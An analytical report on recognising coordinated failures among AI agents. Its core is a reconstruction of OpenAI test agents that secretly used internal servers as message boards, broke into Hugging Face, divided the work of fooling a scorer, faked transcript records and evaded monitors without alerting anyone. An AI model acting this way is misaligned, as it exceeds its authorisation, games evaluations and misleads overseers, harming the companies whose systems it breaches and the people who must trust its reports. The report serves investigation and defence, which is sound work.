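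Shared training is a more immediate problem for Drexler's argument. Suppose 100 agents are invited to join a forbidden scheme, and each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. If they always decide alike, it is 95 per cent. Real instances of one model are between these extremes, because they share their training but differ in their instructions and experiences. Adding more copies therefore makes a scheme much more likely to be reported only if the copies sometimes decide differently.

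Agents can also cooperate without trust if they have common interests. The OpenAI agents were mostly stuck on similar tasks and stood to gain from the same discoveries, so they had little reason to betray each other. The pricing agents also have little reason to do so, as long as each gives enough weight to future profits. Drexler's proposals address common interests too, since developers can give agents different jobs and reward them for catching one another misbehaving. But that only works if someone acts on the reports. Some of DeepMind's agents objected to the cheating and had a place to complain, and it still spread.

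Vaid's results offer some support for mixing models in a team. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time, and two such warnings nearly eliminated cheating when the system had not yet approved it. But Vaid tested each model separately, so nobody knows whether agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna would have heeded a Claude agent's warnings, or whether Claude would have resisted cheating if the rest of its team cheated.

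People also disagree about how this will develop. Anderson predicts that groups of rogue agents will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents they formed from, because an agent with a big goal has more reason to recruit help. Anderson admits the OpenAI incident is mixed evidence for this, since those agents never moved on from trying to pass their test. *frontier labs need an antimemetics division*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the spread of ideas among language models "remarkably tame" so far, apart from that incident, but predicts that this will change as networks of agents become common.

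### One company's model or several

Nearly all the evidence for spontaneous coordination comes from instances of one model or from models made by one company. Each of Vaid's teams ran on a single model, as did the three agents in Anthropic's conflict over programming languages. In the OpenAI incident, a research model did most of the damage and agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, but OpenAI made both models.

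There is some evidence that one message could influence agents from different companies. Papadopoulos and colleagues developed some of their self-spreading instructions using Claude Haiku 4.5 and found that these usually worked on Google's Gemini 3 Flash as well. This doesn't mean the agents would cooperate, and Papadopoulos and colleagues expect an idea to be less likely to survive in a mixed population.

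*For Your Eyes Only* (Shirnin and Kudelya, 2026) compared pairs of instances from the same model family with pairs from different families. One instance wrote descriptions of two words, and the other, with no shared memory, had to work out from them which word the first had been given as its target. Same-family pairs did better. Both instances were playing an explicit game and trying to succeed, so the results show how well models can coordinate, not how often they would choose to.

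In AISI's tests, both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol acted outside the exercise, but AISI does not report that they worked together. But the agent's public offer of help was open to any model that could read it. Agents from different companies increasingly use the same websites, code libraries and markets, and a rival company's agent can see a posted price or a note on GitHub as easily as a copy of the agent that left it can.

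In the Ohio example, then, both coordination and a shared flaw are more plausible among the eight utilities that use the same model than among all twelve.

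## How was the coordination of 1,200 OpenAI agents recognised?

On 12 May 2026, during a training run at OpenAI, an AI agent needed a protein database file it could not reach. It reasoned that another agent might have a copy, so it left a note in Artifactory, a store of software packages on OpenAI's internal network: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" OpenAI meant such agents to work in isolation. Staff saw signs of contact between them in May and June, but the company first described their coordination publicly on 5 August, when two employees spoke about it at the Black Hat security conference (SC Media, 2026).

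### Notes in a package store

From 13 May other agents found the notes and began to leave their own, which turned the store into a message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, they didn't need to break in because the company had given them all the same login. By 26 May agents had also exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly by using information from the board. Around then, an internal team noticed an agent using the board and getting online without permission.

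On 27 June a security tool reported that something on the research network was probing other machines for open connections. Responders traced the probing to a run of ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden code, called a flag. They saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not have to stop, and OpenAI has not explained why. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to look for weaknesses, so the staff may have thought that an ordinary test had overrun its limits.

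Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic overwhelmed Artifactory, and it stopped working. The next day responders found an unauthorised administrator account and software for running commands on the server, so they treated the problem as a compromised server. They took it offline, withdrew the shared login and brought a rebuilt version online, which also erased the board. OpenAI says those leading the response did not know about the board or how much the agents' messages mattered. The company believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

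By the afternoon of 8 July the agents had a new board, where they wrote messages as the names of folders. They could create these folders without the login that OpenAI had withdrawn. Many of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained while the first board was in use. The behaviour had come back by a different route two days after the rebuild, which should not have happened if only the server was at fault. This was the best evidence so far that the problem lay with the agents. But OpenAI was not monitoring the agents' written reasoning in these tests, and the new board set off no alarm.

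### An intrusion without a known attacker

On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face credentials that their owners had exposed on the internet. Between 11 and 13 July agents used these credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers, until the company cut off their access. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described the intruder as an autonomous system of AI agents working through "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes" (isolated temporary computers). The company had recorded more than 17,000 events but did not know which model had produced them. It supposed that an attacker had either bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used a freely available model that had none. It reported the case to law enforcement.

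Hugging Face had recognised within days that it was dealing with AI agents on a large scale, but it assumed that someone was using them as a tool. This was reasonable, since attack software normally has an owner. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) called the case one of the first in which an AI agent had driven a cyberattack.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its own data. Two days later, at 12:03 UTC, a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual access requests linked to Artifactory. Responders connected the requests to ExploitGym and began stopping the test runs that evening. At first, they had no indication that the alert was related to Hugging Face.

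The connection came from an account at an outside storage company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The agents had been storing files in the account, and on 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among those files. When OpenAI asked for help revoking them, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so, as Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face had replaced two of the credentials while dealing with its own intruder. It had also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account.

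The credentials alone showed only that the two companies might be investigating the same event, because two unrelated attackers can steal the same credentials. The server name was much stronger evidence, since an unrelated attacker would have little reason to send traffic through OpenAI's package store. Together with the shared account, it ruled out coincidence as a serious possibility. Each company had held part of this evidence for at least several hours, and Hugging Face perhaps for days, but they could find the match only by comparing records.

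The match showed who was responsible but not how the agents had worked together. OpenAI's responders knew about the board by then, since they disabled 311 parts of Artifactory that the agents had used for messages. But when OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July, it described models "hyperfocused" on solving a test and did not mention a board. In its own reconstruction, quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face attributed about 17,600 actions to "the agent". It had recovered these actions from logs on a sandbox that the intruder had used. Many of OpenAI's agents sent their work through one hijacked sandbox, so Hugging Face could easily have mistaken hundreds of agents for one.

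OpenAI's three main alarms had responded to network probing, a server failure and odd requests for access. None was designed to detect agents talking to each other. The agents could have alerted a person themselves, but METR found no case of this in a search of about 1,300 transcripts. It found between three and six cases in which an agent considered doing so.

### Tracing the messages

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They worked from board entries and from transcripts, which record an agent's reasoning, its actions and the results. Their view of the incident changed as OpenAI supplied more of both.

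| Visit | Transcripts | Board entries | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, later 285 | 150,000, later 1.2 million | Nothing with confidence |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | The agents had worked together, but perhaps not in a sophisticated way |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | Hundreds of agents had run large joint projects |

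Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files, which the agents had to split because the board limited the length of each entry. The entries from the period under investigation formed more than 70,000 messages and files when reassembled.

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. Such a search finds agents that attacked Hugging Face but can miss those that gave advice, handed out work or tested ideas. To find out how much the transcripts missed, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and they could find the writers of only three. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30 per cent of the agents' activity.

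For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen only because they mentioned the board's address. The investigators sampled another 100 messages and traced 99 to an agent, and 93 of those to the exact action that posted the message. Some transcripts broke off early or lost a stretch when a container (the agent's working environment) was reset, so METR estimates that the transcripts cover a little over 90 per cent of activity on the board.

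Tracing also showed that the names on the board belonged to different agents. METR was at first unsure whether each name referred to one agent, because a few agents using many aliases could have produced a board with a thousand names. "PHASEONE", which appeared in many messages, was part of the names of two agents that both had a task called PhaseOneDecompresserFuzzer. Until the third visit, the investigators had thought it was a stage of a project.

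The order of events was harder to establish, because the transcripts recorded times only for the start and end of each run. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen the time, for instance by asking its computer for the date, and estimated the times in between. When they hid a known time and estimated it from the others, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8 per cent were within five minutes, though the worst was off by about nine hours. The estimates can therefore show which agent followed which over an afternoon, but not within a few seconds.

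### From a request for help to an attack

The agent that started the main board, PHASEONE10841, had worked out that its task was impossible because the flaw it was supposed to use could not reveal the flag. At about 23:00 UTC on 8 July, it posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

About ten hours after the first message, a second agent arrived with the same task and much more computing time left. METR calls it PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI asked for part of the name to be withheld. The agent asked its predecessor for notes, received a file of findings and began handing out work. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. The investigators traced these chains for 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had received work that led back to PHASEONE[big].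 Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17 to 48 per cent.

Most of this work was meant to deceive the program that scored the test. The agents worked out how to calculate the flags within hours, but they had read in the ExploitGym paper that a flag counted only if the agent had used the intended flaw. They expected the scorer to check their transcripts and disqualify them. Breaking into Hugging Face began as an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. But OpenAI's version never checked how an agent had obtained its flag, so any of them could have passed by submitting the calculated one.

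Early on 11 July an agent showed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server. Another reproduced the result and posted it on the board. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent. METR bases the 90 per cent figure on 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and adds that some of them may have taken part only briefly. About 700 of the 1,200 agents joined the attack.

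### Could they have been cheating separately?

Each agent might have decided on its own to cheat, found the same weak point in Artifactory and then turned to the same website for answers. This would be a common-cause failure, and it explains a good deal of what happened. At the time of the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, yet 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Each unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as each of the other 700:

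(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to use the board. Impossible tasks and plenty of time thus gave many agents the same reason to look for a way round the rules before any of them had read a message. Some reached the same idea separately, as when PHASEONE10841 started its board without knowing that other agents had started a smaller one several hours earlier.

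Separate motives also explain much of the rush to join the attack. METR had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent. The model classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned a wish to help other agents. These labels suggest that few of the agents joined simply because another agent told them to, though the investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully.

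Agents that were cheating separately would not have spoiled their own chances to help others. The system shut an agent down once it submitted its answer, so an agent working alone had nothing to gain from learning what the scorer did next. Several agents nevertheless left scripts to report the scorer's actions to the board after they were shut down. One of these scripts, which about half a dozen other agents had helped to prepare, sent back the beginning of the command that started the scorer. Other agents ran experiments that crashed their own runs. Many of them believed they had already disqualified themselves by looking at a calculated flag, so crashing them may have seemed a small sacrifice, but it makes sense only if they expected others to use the results.

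The agents also waited for each other's replies, which decided whether they went ahead. In one case OpenAI described, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. In a different case, an agent that wanted to email the owner of a private dataset asked the board for consent and dropped the plan when another agent vetoed it.

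The number of messages agents sent each other makes it even less plausible that they were cheating separately. METR counted 24,778 messages addressed by one agent to another, using a strict rule that probably missed many more. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, agents began signing important messages cryptographically so that readers could check who had sent them. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and the board held 429 signed messages.

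The transcripts also let the investigators distinguish copying from independent invention. The first personal mailbox, a folder where others could leave messages for one agent, appeared on the evening of 9 July, and nobody used it. About five hours later another agent created a second one, apparently without having seen the first. A third appeared about eight hours after that, and within minutes an agent looked at it and wrote in its reasoning that it would adopt the new convention. To someone reading only the board, this would have looked like one idea steadily spreading. PHASEONE10841 made the opposite mistake about its own board when other agents answered its request and it concluded that they had all discovered messaging at the same time.

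The incident therefore began with a common cause, the impossible tasks. It then grew through contagion as agents picked up methods and beliefs from the board. It became explicit coordination once they divided the work and waited for each other's signals. It was also collusion, because this coordination went against the interests of both OpenAI and Hugging Face.

The coordination was not especially efficient. Agents ignored requests to pause and overwrote each other's work, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan. METR could not tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. By 13 July, the agents still had no general method for fooling the scorer they imagined.

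An interruption during the attack offers a rough test of how much the agents depended on a few leaders. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped running at once. All eleven of the attack's main coordinators were gone by early that day. The agents that stopped came from two batches with different starting times and had not expected to run out of computing time, so METR thinks an unidentified outside process killed them.

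Activity on the board fell sharply afterwards, but OpenAI's timeline shows that the remaining agents downloaded a private dataset later that day and Hugging Face's source code early the next day. The attack could evidently continue without its leaders, perhaps because they had already posted the access and tools the others needed.

### How reliable is the record?

Investigators from outside OpenAI could study only what the company agreed to show them. OpenAI limited the inquiry to seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a shorter period, starting on 7 July, and nearly all of METR's data is from that date onward. The investigators saw one transcript from before the rebuild of Artifactory and did not examine how OpenAI had responded. OpenAI is therefore the source for what is known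 about the notes in May, the decision of 27 June and the beliefs of the people involved, and it has an interest in how its decisions look.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says it noted every deletion that mattered to its conclusions. It also admits that it chose some of its wording partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, though it stands by its findings.

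The agents had also tampered with the evidence. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, contained faked records of the commands an agent had run or the results it had received. The agents were trying to mislead the scorer, not human investigators. The fakes METR found were all small, obvious tests, and it cannot rule out that it missed more convincing ones.

OpenAI's technical report says that no tampering OpenAI observed affected the logs its scorers and monitors use, but METR found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. Both can be true if the scorers and monitors use logs other than those transcripts, though neither report explains the difference.

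The board's contents may also be unreliable. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that stored it, and METR had no transcripts from that day. Earlier attempts to delete messages had apparently failed. Faked commands or deleted entries could hide part of what the agents did, but they could hardly have produced tens of thousands of messages that match the reasoning of the agents that wrote and answered them. The finding of coordination is therefore better supported than any claim that the record is complete.

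The investigators also relied on AI for most of the analysis because many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It wrote more than a thousand pages, but it missed a large amount of data in an early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR warns that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about and may have exaggerated how well they coordinated. METR found no case of the model lying in its analysis but was not confident that it would have noticed one.

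These weaknesses matter most for judgements about motive, such as why agents joined the attack, because the model had to interpret what it read. They matter less for tracing messages, which AI also did, because a person can check each match by comparing the message with the transcript, and OpenAI used the same method on a sample of 2,000 messages. Hugging Face's logs, the only major source that did not come from OpenAI, confirm the intrusion but contain little about how the agents organised it.

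### Was it one system or many?

One company ran about 1,200 instances of two models. METR estimates that the research model accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5 per cent. Sol accounted for about 10 per cent of the transcripts that mentioned the board (122 of 1,196), twice its share of the attack. Its agents may have been less inclined to join, or they may have had less time or easier tasks.

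The shared model probably made coordination easier. PHASEONE10841's first message was a string of abbreviations that most people could not have understood, but other agents often understood such messages immediately. METR suggests this was because the agents were instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

None of the agents alerted a person, which also suggests a shared disposition. If each of the 1,200 agents had an independent 1 per cent chance of alerting someone, the chance of none doing so would be 0.99¹²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 170,000. So either each agent's chance of reporting was far below 1 per cent, or their decisions were closely linked. Some of the few agents that considered reporting saw no way to reach a person, which would have made any model less likely to report.

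Although the agents had the same weights, they knew different things and acted differently. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never used the board. Those that did had to ask each other for information, argue over plans and prove who they were. A few read about the attack and refused to take part.

Counting the agents by their goals, as Arbel and colleagues propose, gives no clear answer either. An agent that gave up its own chance of passing so that others could pass behaved like the twin who is content as long as her sister gets her way. Other agents were less willing to give up their own results. One promised to sacrifice its run, then tried to delay doing so for two hours until another agent pressed it to keep its promise. The agent that had first suggested leaving scripts behind for the scorer removed its own scripts minutes before submitting, because it judged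 the risk to its own result too high.

It is more accurate to describe the attack as the work of many agents than of one, because they could not have carried it out in this way without exchanging messages. To stop it, OpenAI had to think about models as well as agents. On 19 July, agents running on a third model, which had not taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, found keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used them to regain administrator access. By 23 July OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family. It then found another version still running, which it shut down on 29 July.

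## What evidence tells the explanations apart?

METR could reconstruct how OpenAI's agents had worked together because OpenAI supplied the agents' messages and reasoning. Investigators of a power failure would probably start with much less, such as a list of the systems that stopped, when each one stopped, and any surviving logs.

How well evidence separates two explanations depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one than under the other. The timing of the utilities' stoppages is strong evidence against coincidence, but it does little to distinguish a shared fault from an agreed plan, since either could stop twelve systems at once.

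The table lists seven signs and what each explanation predicts. It leaves out human attackers, who could produce almost any of these patterns.

| Sign | Coincidence | Common cause | Cascade | Contagion | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order and spacing of onsets | No pattern | Close together, or in the order the trigger arrived | One after another, as reserves run out or load builds up | One after another, as agents read each other's output | At an agreed time, or in response to one another |
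| Match with the dependency graph | None | None needed | Close | Follows who reads whose output | Follows who can contact or observe whom |
| What the failed systems share | Nothing relevant | The faulty part or trigger, which spared systems lack | A link to a failed system | A channel | A channel or a view of each other, and often a model |
| Traces of communication | Routine traffic | Routine traffic | Routine traffic, until it stops | The copied claim or instruction | Plans and replies if explicit, none if tacit |
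| Division of labour | None | None; systems duplicate each other | None | Little; agents copy each other | Often |
| Actions costly to one agent but useful to others | Only by accident | Only by accident | Only by accident | If the copied instruction calls for them | Often |
| Response when one system is isolated | None | None | Its dependants fail, or the spread stops | The spread stops on that route | Others adjust, take over its activity or find a new channel |

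### Onset times and the epidemic curve

Epidemiologists have a similar problem when many people fall ill at about the same time. They draw an epidemic curve, a bar chart of how many people fell ill in each hour, day or week. A training lesson from the CDC, the US public health agency, describes the usual shapes. If people ate the same contaminated meal, the curve climbs quickly to one peak and falls more slowly, with most cases inside one incubation period (the time between infection and illness). If contaminated food stays on sale for weeks, the curve rises gradually and may level off. If a disease passes from person to person, the curve has progressively taller peaks, one incubation period apart.

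The spacing between cases matters as much as the shape of the curve. In the lesson's hepatitis A example, one person fell ill about one incubation period before the other 16, and so may have infected them. If investigators know which disease it is, and people caught it from a single source, they can also count back from the curve to work out when the exposure happened, according to another CDC lesson.

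For software, a system's settings can sometimes take the place of the incubation period. Suppose the utilities that exchange load forecasts fetch them every three minutes. If the Ohio system halted at 2:10 and others followed at 2:13, 2:16 and 2:19, the failure probably spread through the forecasts. If the other eleven instead all halted at 2:19, seconds after a storm warning appeared on the weather feed, the warning would be the likely cause.

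Real outbreaks are often less clear-cut. *Gastro-enteritis outbreak among Nordic patients with psoriasis in a health centre*, a study from Gran Canaria, concluded that a common source infected the people who fell ill on 2 and 3 November, and that the illness then spread mainly from person to person. *Emergence of New Norovirus Variants on Spring Cruise Ships* examined outbreaks on 13 ships and had epidemic curves for three. One curve indicated a single source, but the investigators could not identify it. Epidemiologists therefore use the curve alongside other evidence. In the outbreaks covered by *Epidemiologic Trends, Genetic Diversity, and Risk Factors of Norovirus Outbreaks in Beijing*, experts also relied on case investigations, hygiene inspections and laboratory tests.

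The method is less reliable for AI because agents have no natural incubation period. An agent can act on a message within a second or wait a week. If the logs record times only to the minute, a failure that passes through twelve systems in 20 seconds looks like a single shared event.

Staged updates cause the opposite mistake. Suppose a supplier sends a faulty update to 1 per cent of its customers on Monday, 10 per cent on Tuesday and the rest on Wednesday. The failures will come in growing peaks a day apart, as if the machines had infected each other. Unlike a virus, coordinating agents could also choose their timing and so produce any curve.

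Systems can repeatedly fail at the same time without planning to. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) considers agents that compete for a limited resource. Their choices are uncorrelated if each decides independently and at random whether to use it, but agents that apply similar reasoning to the same history tend to make the same choice at once and overload the resource.

### Dependencies and shared parts

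A cascade should follow the dependency graph, and investigators can check how closely it does. Five of the twelve utilities exchange forecasts. If the order of failure were random, the chance that those five would be the first five to fail is

1 ÷ (12! ÷ (5! × 7!)) = 1 ÷ 792

Such a match would be strong evidence that the forecasts mattered, unless the five had something else in common, such as a region or a contractor. A poor match would be weaker evidence that they didn't matter, because the map may be incomplete, just as a diagram of OpenAI's network would not have shown that agents could communicate through its package store.

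A match also doesn't separate a cascade from contagion, since both follow links. To tell them apart, investigators have to look at what each system received just before it halted. If a forecast it needed never arrived, the system may have been unable to continue. If everything it needed arrived along with a warning about tampering, the warning is the more likely cause.

To test for a common cause, investigators also need to look at systems that did not fail. Suppose 40 utilities use AI dispatch systems, all 40 read the weather feed, and ten run the shared model. Eight of those ten halted (80 per cent), compared with four of the other 30 (13 per cent), so the model made a difference. The weather feed can't be the whole explanation, because 28 systems read it and kept working. The two systems that ran the model and kept working are especially useful to study, because whatever protected them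 may reveal the fault.

Without this comparison, a search for shared parts will nearly always succeed, because any twelve computer systems have something in common, such as a cloud provider, a time server or a piece of free software. A shared model is also consistent with both coordination and a common cause.

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how often models agree when they have no reason to. They gave 301 people and 16 models open questions, such as naming a city or a colour. In one version, any valid answer would do. In the others, the instructions promised a reward either for matching an unseen partner's answer or for differing from it. The table shows how often two answers matched.

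| Pair | Any valid answer | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

Two people are about 2.2 times (31 ÷ 14) as likely to give the same answer when they are trying to match as when they are not. For two copies of one model, this likelihood ratio is only about 1.2 (72 ÷ 58), so their agreement is very weak evidence that they were trying to match.

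The particular answer the agents agree on can be much better evidence. When the models had to name a positive number, they chose 1 in 5.8 per cent of cases if any answer would do, but in 78.8 per cent if they were trying to match, a ratio of almost 14. An investigator should therefore find out what the agents normally do, and take more notice when they all converge on something else. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact ratios may differ for current ones.

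### Traces of communication

Messages between the failed systems don't settle whether they coordinated, because agents can exchange information without meaning to. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave groups of four agents short arithmetic tasks and a place to store their working. In each group, two agents each had half the information needed for a joint answer. The instructions described the store as a convenience for the agent's own work and never mentioned other agents.

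Agents running on GPT-6 Astra read each other's entries in all 50 runs. When the researchers removed an instruction to check the workspace again before submitting, the agents did so in only 1 of 50. They had all looked in the workspace at the start, when it was empty, and without the instruction they didn't look again.

In another version of the experiment, agents running on GPT-5 nano appeared to coordinate in 17 of 50 runs, because they read entries that other agents had written. Most of these readings were accidental. Two agents had picked the same name for an entry, such as "calc" or "temp", and one had overwritten the other's work. The agent whose work was overwritten then opened the entry and found the other agent's number. When Abrahamsson and colleagues counted only entries whose names the reader had not used itself, the count fell from 17 runs to 2. None of the 50 runs produced the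 correct joint answer.

Deliberate messages don't prove coordination either. According to *CooperBench* (2026), programming agents that told each other their plans often failed to carry them out. Investigators need to check whether a message changed what the receiving agent did, for instance whether the agent abandoned what it was doing right after reading the message.

An incident on a small German wiki shows that statistics can mislead in both directions. For about six weeks in mid-2026, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI models used the wiki to pass each other answers to timed research questions. The Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, publicised the incident and released the wiki's records. In *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, Murtuza (2026) tested whether different agents edited the same page within 24 hours of each other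 more often than they would if the names on the edits were shuffled.

The first test gave a result that chance would produce only about once in 2,000 attempts. It was worthless, because the program had already discarded every pair in which one agent made both edits. All 2,286,667 remaining pairs involved two different agents, so no shuffle could have produced a higher share. In the corrected test, 89 per cent of pairs involved different agents, significantly less than shuffling produced. Agents often edited the same page several times in a row, and this pattern outweighed all others in the result.

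The agents were plainly coordinating, although the corrected result seems to count against it. Murtuza found the language of relayed answers, deadlines and requests for help in 4,320 edits, nearly a third of the total. An investigator who had only the times and names would have missed this evidence.

A lack of messages proves even less. In one of the test environments in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026), the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. If agents that aren't colluding never write such messages, finding none multiplies the odds of collusion by a likelihood ratio of 227 ÷ 229, or 0.99, which leaves them almost unchanged. Investigators may also be searching in the wrong place. After the wiki came to light, volunteers kept finding other websites where agents had gathered, according to Axios' *Researchers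 playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

### Division of labour

A shared fault tends to make systems do the same thing. If one agent instead collects passwords while another tests them and a third stores the results, something has divided the work. Copies of one model seem to have trouble doing this without communicating. Those tested by Ballestero and colleagues often gave the same answer even when the instructions rewarded them for differing. A clean division of work among many copies therefore suggests that they exchanged messages or that someone assigned the roles.

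*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) presents a way to look for roles in a record of what agents did. In the main experiments, ten agents each guessed a number, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not talk to each other and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten responded to "too high" by cutting their guesses equally, the total would swing back and forth past the target, so they did better when some changed their guesses and others kept theirs.

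Riedl compared the real record with altered copies. Shuffling the guesses among the agents removes any stable roles. Shifting each agent's guesses in time preserves that agent's habits but breaks the alignment between agents. If a pattern in the real record disappears from one of the altered copies, it depended on whatever that alteration removed.

Agents with no assigned personality showed little coordinated alignment. Giving each one a personality produced stable differences between them, but their guesses complemented each other in pursuit of the target only when Riedl also told them to think about what the others might do. Stable roles can therefore come from the agents' instructions. One utility's dispatch agent might handle repairs while another's buys power because the utilities set them up that way. An agent that dropped its usual job to fill a gap left by another would be more suspicious.

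### Sacrifices and plus factors

Competition law has dealt with a similar question for decades. Companies in a market with few sellers often raise their prices together because each watches the others, and US courts don't treat this alone as an illegal agreement. They also look for "plus factors", further facts that are hard to explain unless the companies had agreed.

*Plus Factors and Agreement in Antitrust Law* (Kovacic, Marshall and colleagues, 2011) lists the main signs that companies are colluding. They include actions that would hurt a company unless its rivals were following the same plan, regular opportunities to communicate, unusually high profits, and suspicious conduct with no plausible business reason. For example, real competitors would have welcomed a rival's poor sales, but when one producer in a vitamins cartel fell short of its agreed market share, the two other European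 producers bought goods from it to make up the difference.

Kovacic and colleagues measure the strength of a plus factor, S, by its likelihood ratio:

S = (chance of seeing the factor in a cartel) ÷ (chance of seeing it without one)

In their illustration, 15 per cent of cartels tell sales staff to put price before volume, but only 0.1 per cent of competing companies do, so S, the ratio of the two rates, is 150. Stable market shares occur in two-thirds of cartels and a fifth of competitive markets, so S is about 3.3. If the initial probability of a cartel is 25 per cent, finding the sales instruction raises it to 98 per cent, while finding stable shares raises it to 53 per cent.

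Several modest factors can add up to a strong case. But *Plus Factors in Price-Fixing Litigation* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) reports that courts in dozens of cases have considered the factors one at a time and dismissed each as insufficient on its own.

Action against an agent's own interest seems to be the most useful factor for AI. OpenAI's agents crashed their own test runs to get information for others, and an agent on the German wiki apparently gave up some of its own performance to help one that had fallen behind. But a company's interest is fairly clear, because it makes a profit or a loss, and an agent's is not. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) points out that agents' identities are less sharply defined than people's. Like the twins in Arbel and colleagues' example, an agent may be just as content if a copy succeeds, and training as a subagent may have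 taught it to help whoever asks.

Some sacrifices are also smaller than they look. METR found that agents recruiting for these risky experiments looked for others with little of their budget left. Those agents had less to lose than ones that had just started.

Economists can study known cartels to estimate how often a plus factor appears in them, but nobody has a comparable collection of coordinated AI failures. Courts also use plus factors to separate agreements from cases where companies merely respond to each other, which is usually legal. An official trying to keep the power on needs to know about this tacit coordination as well.

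Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, add that investigators can trace a cartel's decisions to particular people, while developers can copy, modify or restart an agent very easily. It may be nearly impossible to prove that an agent intended to coordinate rather than stumbled into a profitable pattern. They also describe a more modest use of plus factors, in which officials could use them to decide which agents' records to examine first. Regulators of wholesale electricity markets do something similar when they routinely run statistical checks for signs such as several generators holding back capacity together, then investigate suspicious cases more closely.

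### Isolating one system

Investigators who disconnect a system know exactly what changed and when, which they can't learn from old logs. Abrahamsson and colleagues did this on a small scale by giving each agent a private store while leaving its instructions the same. When they shared a store, both agents had reached the correct joint answer in 49 of 50 runs in one version of the experiment and 47 of 50 in the other. They never reached it in either version with private stores, so the shared store must have carried the information.

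Outside a laboratory, the most striking response to isolating a system would be for another system to take over its activity. This would be good evidence of coordination only if investigators had checked that no automatic backup could have caused it, because engineers often design systems to take over from one another, as Microsoft did with its traffic management.

Several agents may also restore deleted material for separate reasons. When a volunteer moderator deleted pages from the German wiki, 53 agents recreated some of them. Each may have needed the page for its own work. Murtuza found that editing on a page usually declined in the week after a deletion, so the recreated pages were exceptions.

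### The twelve utilities by Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how to combine these signs. It starts with a prior, which is the probability of each explanation before anyone considers the evidence. Investigators multiply each prior by the likelihood, the chance of seeing the evidence if that explanation is true. They then divide each product by the sum of all the products, so that the probabilities add up to 100 per cent:

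P(explanation, given the evidence) = (prior × likelihood) ÷ (sum of prior × likelihood for every explanation)

Suppose the investigators of the utilities' stoppages have ruled out a human attacker. They have three pieces of evidence:

- All twelve systems halted within nine minutes.
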